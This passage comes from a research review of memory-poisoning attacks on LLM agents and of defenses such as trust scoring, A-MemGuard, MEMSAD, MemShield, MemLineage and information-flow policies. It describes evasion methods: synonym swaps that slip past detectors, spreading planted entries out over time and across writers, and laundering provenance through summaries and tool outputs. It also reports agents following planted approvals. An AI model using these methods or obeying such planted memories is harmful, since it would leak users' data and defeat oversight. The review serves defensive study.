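The untrained version has an ASR of 0% on the static attack (first column) because it rejected nearly everything, and it completed none of the harmless tasks. Under the adaptive attacks, it approved some of the harmful actions, often because the manager had copied the attacker's false claims of authorization into its notes. The ASR on the static attack doesn't show either of these failures.

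The trained version completed 94.4% of the harmless tasks. Its notes usually marked the attacker's claims as suspicious, which also helped the judge. In the second row, an attack on the memory manager made no difference to a system without one, as expected. All the success rates in the table are consistent with a test set of 24 attacks. If the set was that size, the rise from 8.3% to 12.5% represents one more successful attack.

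Wang and colleagues then let the attacker read the defense's internal messages after each rejection. With the same search as before, the ASR stayed at 12.5%. A more capable coding agent reached 16.7% when it read the judge's reasons and 25% when it also read the shadow memory. It stopped giving orders to the defense and added innocent explanations that neither the manager nor the judge could check. If Wang and colleagues had used only the weaker search, they would have concluded that seeing the messages doesn't help an attacker.

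In a second set of tests, the attacker controlled only web pages and other tool results, and every adaptive attack had a 0% success rate against the trained ShadowMem. The user's request was genuine in these tests, so the defense could compare each action with it. Maria's assistant is usually in this situation while she is using it. But if the assistant treats a false memory from an earlier session as something she said, it could be harder to tell her requests from the attacker's text. These tests didn't cover that case.

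### What such tests cost, and what researchers skip

Running a separate search for every combination could take 57,600 trial runs before the held-out tests begin. Das and colleagues' four backends, each tested undefended and with every defense that fits it, make 18 combinations. With five subjects and two models, that means 180 searches, each trying eight emails per round for up to 40 rounds. The limit of 320 attempts per search is still modest next to the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed per test case.

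To save on testing, Das and colleagues skipped the full search on GPT-5 and most combinations of defense and delay. They also shuffled the sessions for only two backends, both undefended, so it is unknown whether the defenses that reached 0% to 5% would do so with the conversations in a different order.

Leong covered many more models by running each one only a few times with a fixed attack. Ten runs can easily be too few to show that an attack works. Four models, including GPT-5.5, saved the attacker's address but sent nothing there in their first 10 runs, so Leong ran each of them 30 more times. GPT-5.5 sent mail to the attacker in eight of those 30 runs. Leong did not rerun the other 25 models. Wang and colleagues tested attacks of at most 24 turns, the longest their benchmark offered, which is short for a memory that may last for months.

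An attacker who wants tax data from the users of one email assistant has to beat only one model, one backend and one defense, which takes just one of the 180 searches.

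## Can filters and trust scores recognize a poisoned memory?

Filters and trust scores can recognize some poisoned memories, mainly those that contain commands or that an attacker planted in a conspicuous pattern. They do much worse on plain false statements, which can be worded just like true ones. Several detectors with near-perfect published results also did much worse against attacks adapted to them.

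### What 360 false statements did to a memory

Karunanidhi tested plain false statements on LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answer to each question in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that stated it. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, and the planted exchanges gave the number as 15. The 360 exchanges contained no commands and made up 1.2% of the stored memories.

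For each question, the memory system retrieved the 15 best matches, and a language model answered from those. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi expresses this as utility retained:

utility retained = accuracy under attack / accuracy without an attack = 0.300 / 0.850 ≈ 35%

Unlike an ASR, this measure also reflects the cases where the model gives up or makes some other mistake.

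A false statement ranked first for every question, and false statements took up three of the 15 places. The true statement was usually among the 15 too. In a closely related version of the test, the system retrieved the true evidence for 99% of the questions, but its accuracy was only 32%. Most of the damage therefore probably came from the answering model, which received conflicting statements and had no good way to choose between them.

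### Why the filter let everything through

Karunanidhi, who develops the open-source memory system Aegis, ran these tests on it. Aegis screens each entry in four stages before saving it. It checks the format, searches for passwords and other secrets, applies fixed rules for typical injection phrases, and asks a language model for a verdict. Karunanidhi compared this filter with others on known indirect injections and on harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks.

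| Filter | Indirect injections caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, first three stages | 62% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all four stages | 83.2% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as the only judge | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| ProtectAI's detector | 66% | 42.8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 6.5% |

(The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false alarm rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to the first three stages alone.)

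Aegis is therefore a reasonably good injection filter, but it refused none of the 360 false statements.

A better filter of the same kind probably wouldn't help. Nothing in the wording of "You have 15 playlists" shows that it is false, as with the false announcement about Maria's meeting. If the filter already had the right number, the agent wouldn't need the memory. The filter could compare each new entry with the stored ones, but a contradiction shows only that one of the two is wrong or out of date. If Maria's office really moves its meeting to Friday, the true announcement will contradict her older notes just as the false one would.

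Other kinds of planted text can look equally normal. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 documents that read like company compliance policies and told agents to include customer or patient identifiers in their reports. Two safety classifiers, one trained on memory poisoning, flagged none of these documents but flagged all ten entries modeled on the MINJA and AgentPoison attacks.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) examines attacks that use false records of the agent's own reasoning. An anomaly detector tuned to avoid flagging legitimate work caught only 6 of 24 variants. Cryptographic signatures gave no protection, because they verify where a record came from but not whether it is true.

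### Ranking memories by trust

A system that can't keep false statements out can still rank them lower when it retrieves memories. Aegis does this by adding up several terms, two of which matter here:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust depends only on the channel the memory came through. It is 0 for untrusted channels, such as web pages, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A true memory from a conversation therefore stays ahead of a false one from a web page as long as

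similarity advantage of the false memory < w_t × 0.7 / w_s

The planted statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the true evidence.

| Setting | w_t | w_s | Advantage that trust can offset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust switched off | – | – | None | 30% |
| As shipped | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 31.7% |
| Corrected | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.544 | 47.5% |

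The shipped setting was so weak that its result was statistically indistinguishable from having no defense. Karunanidhi had chosen the weight by intuition and worked out the formula only afterward. With the corrected setting, a false statement ranked first for only 2% of the questions.

But the corrected setting has a serious drawback. A memory from an untrusted channel now loses 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points, while a perfect match with the question adds only 0.45. Any trusted memory with a similarity above about 0.46 therefore outranks an untrusted memory that matches perfectly. In a long history about related subjects, such trusted memories can easily fill all 15 places.

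To measure this drawback, Karunanidhi labeled the true evidence as untrusted and planted nothing false. Accuracy was 85.83% with trust scoring off and 4.17% with the corrected setting, under which the system didn't retrieve the evidence for any question. For Maria, this would be like losing every phone number she had received by email. However, 96% of the answering model's responses were some form of "I don't know."

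At the same setting, the planted statements in the earlier test still made up 8.8% of the retrieved entries, probably because their wording closely matched the questions. The trust term therefore excluded honest evidence more completely than it excluded the planted statements.

Real systems will rarely receive all their evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system that gets a tenth of its evidence this way would fail to answer about a tenth of the questions it could otherwise answer. In a more favorable test, where only the planted statements and irrelevant parts of the history were labeled untrusted, trust weighting raised accuracy from 32% to 70%. Some of that gain came from removing irrelevant material, so Karunanidhi treats it as an upper bound.

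Karunanidhi argues that no setting in between would work. A trust term large enough to offset a similarity advantage of 0.32 would also rank an honest email with a similarity of 0.6 below every trusted memory above 0.28. This is plausible, but the experiment covered only two settings and one embedding model. Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved memories that may come from untrusted channels, but hasn't built such a cap. It would have to be tight, since the attack needed only three of the 15 retrieval slots.

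None of these attacks adapted to the filter or the ranking. Karunanidhi had planned an adaptive test of the filter but didn't finish it in time. An attacker who tried many phrasings could probably gain a similarity advantage larger than 0.32, so the measured damage is a lower bound for this kind of attack.

### Trust scores based on content

Trust can also depend on what a memory contains. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil and colleagues score the entries of a medical-records agent using several signals:

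- whether keywords or fixed rules mark the text as suspicious
- whether a language model considers it malicious
- whether the agent's code is safe and relevant to the request
- optionally, what happens when the code runs in isolation

The agent ignores memory entries whose trust scores fall below a cutoff. Sunil and colleagues hoped that lowering these scores as entries age would let the memory recover from an attack.

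The trust score cutoff was difficult to set. If it was too strict, the system rejected every entry, and if it was too lenient, subtle attacks got through. One would expect this if good and bad entries get similar scores. For example, a record that looks up the wrong patient can contain safe, relevant code that runs without errors.

### Checking memories against one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares memories instead of judging each one alone. For each request, it retrieves several related memories, usually four, and has a language model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, then removes any memory whose chain differs too much from the others. It stores the rejected chains as "lessons" and checks the agent's later plans against them.

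Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success rates by over 95%. Their results against AgentPoison, across two models and two retrieval methods, show that this figure fits one stage of the attack much better than the attack as a whole:

| Agent | What they measured | No defense | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Poisoned memories retrieved | 100% | 0–2% |
| Medical records | Attack succeeds end to end | 100% | 6–36% |
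| Question answering | Poisoned memories retrieved | 20–38% | 0–18% |
| Question answering | Attack succeeds end to end | 28–54% | 18–43% |

For question answering, end-to-end success was higher than retrieval success even without a defense, so it probably counts some of the agent's ordinary mistakes. A-MemGuard's effect on the medical agent's accuracy on harmless requests ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 12.

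The method assumes that most of the memory is benign, but in practice what matters is whether most of the few memories the agent retrieves for a request are benign. In one of Wei and colleagues' tests, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight, presumably because more benign memories were included in the comparison. With a single memory there is nothing to compare, and the version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* skips the check in that case. Karunanidhi's false statements were 1.2% of the store, but three of them among four retrieved memories would be the majority.

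Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested what happens when an attacker builds such a majority. Their attacker can write to the memory repeatedly and label the entries as the agent's own. The attacker plants false records of completed safety checks, then adds more records that cite the earlier ones. Against A-MemGuard, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on a medical agent, with each of three models. It succeeded in 46% of trials on a question-answering agent, compared with 52% without a defense, and in 38% on a shopping agent, compared with 48% without a defense.

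Other re-tests found that A-MemGuard also rejects many good memories. When Ahad and colleagues ran it on their policy-style documents, it detected 7 of 14 attacks and blocked 8 of 10 legitimate documents. These samples are tiny, and a 95% confidence interval for the share of legitimate documents blocked runs from about 44% to 97%. In a larger test with A-MemGuard's official code, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *MAFIA* that it flagged 72% to 81% of the poisoned records that a medical agent retrieved, but also 41% to 48% of the legitimate ones.

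Karamchandani and colleagues built their own detector, SENTINEL, which looks for signs of forged reasoning, such as a record that cites more earlier cases than the memory contains. It reduced their attack's success rate to between 0% and 6% and flagged none of 326 legitimate records. However, they had compiled its list of suspicious phrases by studying their own attack's templates. SENTINEL no longer gave significant protection when they paraphrased the attack to avoid the patterns it looks for. They call this test preliminary and give no success rate.

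### Measuring how closely an entry matches likely questions

A detector doesn't necessarily have to recognize falsehood. A planted memory has to resemble a future question to be retrieved, and the defender can measure that resemblance before saving it. Gowda, at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this idea in a detector called MEMSAD. It compares each new entry with the user's recent questions and rejects the entry if

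s > μ + κσ

Here s is the entry's similarity score, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known good entries, and κ sets how strict the detector is. The simplest version of s is the entry's similarity to the closest recent question.

Gowda proves that with this simple score, any small, continuous change to an entry's embedding that makes it less suspicious also makes it less likely to be retrieved. The attacker can't improve one without giving up some of the other. Gowda also derives a condition under which detection is certain:

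Δ > κσ + η

Δ is how much closer the planted entry is to the victim's question than the closest known good entry is, and η allows for error in setting the threshold. The guarantee holds only if the recent questions include the victim's question, that question is fairly typical, and nobody has manipulated the question history. It doesn't cover a planted entry that matches the question only slightly better than a good entry does.

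The assumption of continuous change is a problem because attackers edit words. Replacing a word with a synonym can drop an entry's score just below the threshold while leaving its embedding almost unchanged, so the entry remains easy to retrieve. Gowda tested this with an attacker who knew the detector's settings and replaced about four or five words per entry.

| Attack | Caught before the word changes | Escaped after the word changes |
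|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 0%, or 100% if the defender calibrates with the attack's trigger phrase | 100% |
| MINJA | 40% | 80% |
| InjecMEM, which needs a single interaction | 20% | 100% |

The word changes didn't reduce how often the agent retrieved the planted entries. Some of the entries that escaped detection might have done so without the changes, since the detector had missed many in the main test and detection rates varied with the calibration. Gowda also reports that the condition guaranteeing detection still held for MINJA after the changes, with Δ at 0.13 against a required 0.08. If all the assumptions held, no entry that met this condition could have escaped. The 0.13 may be an average, or the experiment may have violated an assumption.

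An extended version of MEMSAD also compares short sequences of letters, which change when an attacker substitutes synonyms. It caught 40% of the altered InjecMEM entries, up from none.

A combination of defenses that didn't include MEMSAD caught every attack in Gowda's main test without false alarms. Its largest component, a watermark that the defender adds to legitimate entries when saving them, got the same result alone. The watermark works only if the defender controls how entries reach the store, and Gowda warns that it fails when automatic saving bypasses that control.

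### Looking for signs of coordination

Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look at the circumstances in which someone planted the memories. Their detector first checks the retrieved entries for three patterns, without reading the text:

- the share of pairs written within a short time of each other
- how much the entries share writers, calculated as 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of entries
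- the largest share of entries with the same context label, such as a session

Suppose an agent retrieves four entries, and one writer added three of them within seconds of each other in the same session. Three of the six pairs are close in time, which gives 0.5. The four entries have two writers, which also gives 0.5. Three of the four share a label, which gives 0.75. MemShield combines these values into a score and flags the batch if the score is too high. Otherwise, a language model judges each entry.

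Across 48 combinations of models, retrieval methods, datasets and attacks, MemShield caught 99% of the poisoned batches and flagged 9.6% of the clean ones. Its pattern check also caught 99% when used alone, compared with 38% for its language-model judge, so the pattern check accounted for nearly all of the detection.

Deshmukh and colleagues then changed the attacks to hide those patterns.

| Change to the attack | Poisoned batches caught |
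|---|---|
| Spread the entries over time | 87% |
| Use different writers | 73% |
| Hide all three patterns | 47% |

MemShield therefore makes an attacker do more work, and an attacker limited to one account and one session may not be able to avoid it. Deshmukh and colleagues exclude single poisoned entries from its scope because one entry has nothing to coordinate with, and they argue that hiding all three patterns effectively turns an attack into that excluded case. But several false statements from different accounts can still reach the agent together and outweigh a true one, so the 47% matters for anyone relying on the defense.

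MemShield also comes with a guarantee about false alarms. Deshmukh and colleagues run the judge on N clean batches and set its threshold so that the chance of flagging a new clean batch is at most

α + 1 / (N + 1)

With α = 0.05 and N = 30, the judge's average false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most about 8.2%, provided that new clean batches resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Individual combinations can exceed this limit, and false alarms from the pattern check are additional. The false alarm rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations.

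The guarantee also doesn't cover missed attacks. With one of the models, Mistral-7B, the judge gave clean entries such high suspicion scores that the threshold rose to its maximum. The judge then flagged nothing, so it met the limit on false alarms but missed every attack.

The clean batches came from question-answering and code-search datasets, so the results don't show how often MemShield would flag ordinary email. If a colleague sends Maria four emails about the same project in an hour, MemShield might flag them because they share a writer, a time and probably a context label. The check also needs accurate records of who wrote each memory and when, and an attacker may be able to disguise both.

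## How do attackers adapt when a defense checks where a memory came from?

Attackers try to get untrusted content labeled as trusted. This is called provenance laundering, and it is the natural response to a provenance gate, which relies on a memory's recorded origin. Rewording a false statement doesn't help the attacker if the record still shows that a stranger sent it. But an agent can easily lose that record, because it often writes its memories in its own words.

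### What the gate labels and what the label controls

In most designs, the software around the model labels each memory when the agent saves it, according to the channel the content came through, such as the user's prompt or the inbox. The software can't rely on the text, because anyone who can write an email can claim in it that Maria has approved the contents.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to store an item from authority to act on it, so the label can restrict what the agent does without restricting what it remembers. Suppose a stranger emails Maria that her caterer has a new bank account. Her assistant may save this and mention it when she asks, but a gate on its actions stops it from paying into that account based on the email alone. The gate doesn't check whether the claim is true, so it also delays the payment if the caterer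 really has changed banks.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a detailed version of such a gate. When the agent saves an entry, the system records who wrote it (the user, the agent, a tool or an outside source), fingerprints of the source data and the surrounding context, and a trust level. The record is signed with the writer's cryptographic key, so nobody without a key can alter it unnoticed. A log lists every entry and keeps a trace of any deletion.

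A signature proves who wrote an entry but not what the writer had been reading. If Maria's assistant summarizes a malicious email, the summary carries the assistant's genuine signature. MemLineage therefore links each new entry to its "parents", the items that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry takes the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

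level(new entry) = max { level(p) : w(p) > τ }

Level 0 means trusted and level 3 means the content came from outside. For example, a summary might draw on Maria's own note (level 0, weight 0.9) and a stranger's email (level 3, weight 0.5). With a threshold of τ = 0.3, both links count and the summary gets level 3. If the email had a weight of 0.2, only Maria's note would count and the summary would get level 0. Raising the threshold therefore weakens the defense, because it excludes more links to outside content.

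The simplest way to set the weights is to give everything in the context a weight of 1. This keeps every recorded link but also marks many harmless memories as untrusted. Alternatively, a second language model can estimate each weight.

Before a consequential action, the gate checks the memories that supplied the action's details, such as the recipient of a payment. If any of them was derived from an outside source, the gate can block the action or ask the user. It can also remove the untrusted text and let the agent try again, or replace the suspect detail with one from a trusted source.

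### How well MemLineage worked

Ouyang and Hou's main results come from a scripted test in which no language model makes any decisions.

| Defense | Entry signed with an unknown key | Entry that arrives through a legitimate channel | Agent's own summary of outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
| Signatures only | Blocked | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds |
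| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The table shows that the mechanism works as designed when the links are correct, but not how often a real agent would record them correctly.

Tests with real models were small. In one, the agent summarized an outside document in the first session and used the summary in the second. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defense and in none with MemLineage. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 2 of 10 runs to zero. GPT-5.2 never took the action even without a defense, so its result can't be used to judge MemLineage.

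Ouyang and Hou also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo on an agent they had set up to trust whatever its tools returned. All six attacks succeeded without a defense, and none did with MemLineage. When the gate simply blocked the attack, the agent completed only two of the six user tasks. Replacing the attacker's values with trusted ones raised this to four. However, those trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, and a real assistant would need a source for them, such as a bank's invoice records.

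Checking each detail separately seems to preserve useful work. In 13 scripted cases, the agent had a legitimate action to take, but its context mixed trusted and untrusted information. A gate that blocks every sensitive action once anything untrusted is in the context allowed none of the 13 actions. MemLineage's per-detail check allowed nine and blocked the attacker's values in all 13 cases.

Ouyang and Hou then looked for ways around their own gate and found three:

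- The agent saves an entry without recording a parent. By default, MemLineage treats such an entry as trusted.
- The untrusted parent's weight falls below the threshold while trusted parents keep theirs, as in the example with Maria's note.
- A chain of summaries weakens the link. If the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later one is 30% weaker, the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. At τ = 0.3, the untrusted label disappears at that step.

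Stricter settings closed all three gaps in the scripted test. One setting refuses any sensitive action based on a memory without a parent, but it also blocked an instruction that the user herself had saved. Ouyang and Hou set the weights by hand in these checks and left a full test with adaptive attacks to future work, so it is unknown how often an attacker could cause these failures in a running agent.

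### Three ways to lose an untrusted origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three laundering channels and a countermeasure for each.

The first channel is the agent's own summary. When Maria's assistant condenses a week of mail into a note, the stranger's claim about the caterer's account reads like something the assistant worked out itself. To prevent this, the system must give every derived memory the label of its least trusted source, however harmless the new wording looks.

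A trusted tool can also return an authentic reply that contains untrusted content. Louck's countermeasure labels a tool's output by the least trusted input to the call. The output counts as trusted only if every input was trusted and the tool is on a list of authoritative sources. A search tool shouldn't be on that list, because an innocent query can return a page that a stranger wrote.

In the third channel, several untrusted items appear to support the same claim independently. A system that counts how many memories support a claim may treat this repetition as confirmation. Louck's countermeasure is to count only trusted, independent sources, meaning ones with separate owners and no shared source of data. For a payment, these might be the company's supplier register and the bank. If two such sources aren't available, the user can approve that one action.

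### How existing kinds of defense did

Louck tested three kinds of existing defense on eight models. Trust scoring allows an action if a memory supporting it looks benign or if several memories agree. Lineage, modeled on MemLineage, blocks an action if it finds a link to an untrusted ancestor. Single-session capability control, modeled on the systems CaMeL and Fides, tracks what each piece of data may be used for, but treats stored memories as clean.

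| Defense | Success of direct poisoning | Success of laundering, averaged over the three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Trust scoring | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Single-session capability control | 84% | 68% |

Trust scoring and capability control gave no protection against laundering, since attacks succeeded 68% of the time with either defense and with no defense. With lineage, the attack success rate was 47% overall. Lineage stopped all the attacks that used false agreement, so the rate for the other two channels must have averaged about 70%.

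These are Louck's own versions of the defenses, not the published systems. Each is a fixed rule that allows or blocks a given kind of memory. The capability-control version attaches no labels to memories, so it allows everything the undefended agent tries to do. The 68% therefore measures how often the models attempted the attacker's action. The result shows a gap in this kind of decision rule, but it doesn't measure how often CaMeL, Fides or MemLineage would fail in use.

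The difference probably matters for MemLineage. Louck's version assumes that summarizing cuts the link to the source, and then trusts the summary. By default, MemLineage links a new entry to whatever the agent has just retrieved, and in its simplest setting that link has full weight. So Louck's result for summaries corresponds to the missing-parent failure that Ouyang and Hou found, not to MemLineage's normal operation.

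A real detector also did better than the trust-scoring result suggests. In a separate experiment on three models, Louck had a language model score each memory for maliciousness and tried a range of cutoffs. At one cutoff, the detector allowed every legitimate action and let 26% of the laundering attacks succeed. Any cutoff strict enough to stop all the attacks also blocked every legitimate action.

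An obvious fix for lineage is to distrust a memory whenever its origin is unclear. Louck compared the two defaults on three models:

| When the origin is unclear | Summary attacks that succeed | Tool-echo attacks that succeed | Legitimate actions allowed, clear origin | Legitimate actions allowed, unclear origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Refuse | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |

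The stricter default stopped attacks through summaries but had no effect on those through tool echoes. A tool echo has a real link to the trusted tool, so its origin isn't unclear and the gate doesn't block it. The stricter default also blocked every legitimate action of uncertain origin. Attacks never succeeded on either channel against Louck's own design, which carries untrusted labels through tool calls.

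### Evidence from other studies

Other researchers have found the same weaknesses. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* simulates the trust rule that takes the lower of an origin score and a content score. Four trusted observations supported a true belief, and an attacker added up to 50 false ones through a channel with an origin score of 0.2. The attack never succeeded through that channel, but it succeeded every time when the same false observations came through a trusted tool and inherited the tool's score. Passing the original low score along with the content brought the success rate back to zero.

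That last result shows what correct labels would achieve. The study didn't include a system for tracking them, which its author considers the hard part of the defense.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models rewrite outside content when they condense it into memories. For example, a web page might suggest a workflow, which the model then records as the user's habit. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, this happened in 96% to 100% of cases across the models that wrote the memories.

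Laundering doesn't always lead to an attack right away. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the memories, 99% of them were laundered, but the agent took the attacker's action in only 8% of the AgentDojo cases. The memory would look fairly safe to a developer who measured only successful attacks, even though it was full of outside claims that a later agent might treat as the user's own.

Xu and colleagues also tested stating the source in the memory's text. On their synthetic cases, this did nothing to stop the attacks. With Qwen2.5-3B, 97% succeeded, compared with 87% for ordinary memories. Asking a language model to work out the source from the text also failed. A strict version blocked all legitimate tasks, and a permissive one let 98% of the attacks through.

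Their own gate ignores the text and reads labels that the platform stores separately. It stopped every unauthorized high-risk action in the main tests and allowed all the legitimate ones. But each legitimate action came with a recorded user confirmation, so this result doesn't show how often the gate would interrupt ordinary work.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) traces the loss of a memory's origin to ordinary program code. Long-running coding agents have to condense their conversation into a summary, which then serves as their memory. Some first turn the whole conversation into one block of plain text with written labels for who said what, and untrusted text can imitate those labels. Others keep the speaker in a separate data field that the text can't change.

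Dabirsiaghi tested nine coding agents with the same planted approval, using each agent's real summarization prompt and method of preparing the conversation. Three models wrote the summaries, with 15 runs per agent.

| How the agent prepares the conversation | Agents | Summaries that recorded the planted approval as the user's |
|---|---|---|
| One block of text | pi, opencode, Aider, OpenHands, Cline | 87–100% |
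| Speaker kept in a separate field | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0% |

The planted text often reached the summary in the second group too, but the summary attributed it to a document. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that the label matters more than whether the text reaches the summary.

A laundered approval was also as effective as a real one. The agent followed each in all five runs in short conversations, and in two of five runs in very long ones. The agent was more cautious overall in the very long conversations, but it didn't distinguish the laundered approval from the real one.

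Keeping the speaker in a separate field prevents the problem. For agents that don't do this, Dabirsiaghi tested an after-the-fact check that compares each statement attributed to the user with what the user typed. It caught 77% of the laundered approvals and wrongly downgraded 2% of legitimate content. Requiring an exact match caught nearly all the laundered approvals but downgraded at least 72% of legitimate content, because summaries paraphrase what the user typed.

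Labels can also disappear when a session ends. Fides keeps its labels only while a session is running. It worked well within a session, but Ahad and colleagues found that it lost the label on an outside document in 101 of 110 cases once the document was stored in shared memory, and the attack succeeded in all 101. This is more direct evidence than Louck's 68% figure that single-session control leaves memory exposed.

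Ahad and colleagues' remedy was to store the label in the database next to the document and remove certain instructions from outside documents when an agent retrieves them. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. They concede that if an agent summarizes an outside document, the summary gets an internal label, which is the same gap as Louck's summary channel. They also concede that an attacker could word the instructions so that the filter doesn't recognize them.

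### Does evading the test weaken the attack?

Another defense from Ahad and colleagues is a monitor that flags documents that turn up in too many agents' searches. In their setup, three agents share a memory and search it for different things. The planted documents turned up in all three agents' searches, while legitimate ones turned up for one agent at most. They claim this puts attackers in a dilemma, because a document narrow enough to avoid the monitor would influence fewer agents.

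The evidence comes from 25 narrower versions of the planted documents. Eleven escaped the monitor but lost their effect, and none escaped and stayed as effective as before. Across all 25, loss of reach correlated closely with loss of effect (r = 0.86).

This makes the trade-off plausible for the versions they tried. But Ahad and colleagues also call the defense immune to the kind of adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues used against twelve published defenses. The 25 versions came from five fixed strategies, not from a search for versions that evade the monitor. The theorem behind the claim shows only that a narrower document succeeds no more often than the original, so a narrower document could still escape the monitor and do some harm.

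Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that several narrow documents, each aimed at one agent, could stay under the monitor's limit and cause harm together. So the dilemma applies at most to an attacker who plants a single document, and even that claim needs a proper adaptive test.

### What to ask when testing a provenance gate

- **Does the label survive every rewrite and every new session?** Testers should read the stored labels as well as count successful attacks. Otherwise they would miss cases like the one Xu and colleagues found, with 99% laundering and 8% attack success.
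- **Does a tool's output keep the label of what the tool read?** Louck's 74% for tool echoes shows that a gate can pass a test on summaries and still fail here.
- **How does the gate decide that two sources are independent?** Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two trusted sources with the same owner. A gate that merely counted sources let 67% of the attacks through, and one that checked ownership let none through.
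- **What happens when labels are missing or wrong?** With 20% of the origin labels missing, Xu and colleagues' gate stayed secure but allowed only 81% of legitimate actions. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, about 9% of the attacks succeeded.
- **What does the gate do to true information from outside?** In the belief-based memory study, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average when a reliable source had to correct a belief through a channel with low trust.
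- **Has anyone searched for attacks on this particular gate?** Ouyang and Hou's three scripted failures are a good place to start, but somebody still has to find out whether an attacker can produce them by sending nothing more than an email.

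## What do defenses with formal guarantees guarantee?

A formal guarantee covers every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. The guarantees for image classifiers covered only tiny changes to a picture. Those for agent memory mostly concern actions. For example, they can ensure that a memory derived from a stranger's email can't cause a payment or an outgoing message, whatever the email says. They don't ensure that the agent will recognize a false memory. They also depend on correct labels and on code that follows the rules in the proof.

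### A policy with two labels

The information-flow policy that Das and colleagues tested on their email assistant is the simplest example. It has two labels, tainted and untainted, and four rules:

1. Every session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Each new memory permanently takes the label its session has at that moment.
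4. In a tainted session, the software blocks every tool that sends, replies to or forwards mail.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a stranger's email plants an instruction, and Maria's assistant follows it in a later session and sends out her data. By rule 4, that later session must be untainted. But to follow the instruction, the assistant must have retrieved it from memory. It saved the instruction after reading the inbox, so rules 1 to 3 gave that memory a tainted label, and retrieving it tainted the later session. The session can't be both tainted and untainted, so the assistant can't have sent the data.

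This argument doesn't depend on the wording of the email or on the model, so searching for a more persuasive email can't break it. An attacker would need a case where the rules don't apply. Das and colleagues name two such cases, one where an agent stores tainted content in memory under an untainted label and one where information leaks through tool arguments.

The policy is secure largely because it stops the assistant from doing part of its job. These are the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

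| Memory backend | ASR, no defense | ASR, policy | Mean utility, no defense | Mean utility, policy | Harmonic mean, no defense | Harmonic mean, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85% | 0% | 74% | 51% | 72% | 0% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 80% | 0% | 94% | 65% | 93% | 0% |
| Retrieval over past conversations | 85% | 0% | 99% | 71% | 99% | 0% |
| Sliding window | 100% | 0% | 86% | 57% | 0% | 0% |

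The harmonic mean is zero because the policy makes two of the seven kinds of task impossible. In one of them, Maria dictates the whole reply to an email and the assistant only has to send it.

Results in daily use could be worse than these figures suggest. An assistant with an explicit list receives the whole list at every turn. Under the four rules, one note saved after Maria opened her mail would therefore stop the assistant from sending anything in later sessions until she deleted the note.

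### A correct proof and a gap in the code

One utility result doesn't fit the rules. A third kind of task, a reply that combines an email with an earlier conversation, also involves reading the inbox and then sending. If the policy had blocked these replies, mean utility could not have exceeded 4/7, or 57%, yet it reached 71% with retrieval. Either the assistant completed these replies without opening the inbox, or some messages got past the block.

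In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a fault that could explain this. They ran the published code on other models. On GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with an explicit list and two of 20 with Mem0. The email search tool marked the session as untrusted in one record but never updated the separate record used to block outgoing mail. The logs of all four successful attacks show this mismatch.

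The logs don't show whether the poisoned memory triggered those messages. Jiang and colleagues call the fault an implementation gap, not a counterexample to the proof. They are right, because the proof assumes that reading the inbox always taints the session. But the assistant leaked data under a policy with a valid proof, and someone who had read only the theorem would have had no reason to look for the missing update.

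### Louck's rule about origins

Louck's design, TMA-NM, restricts individual actions instead of whole sessions. When the agent saves a memory, trusted software records its origin from the channel it came through, and the origin determines what the memory may do:

| Origin | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| The user, or a trusted tool | Support a consequential action |
| The agent's own notes | Inform answers |
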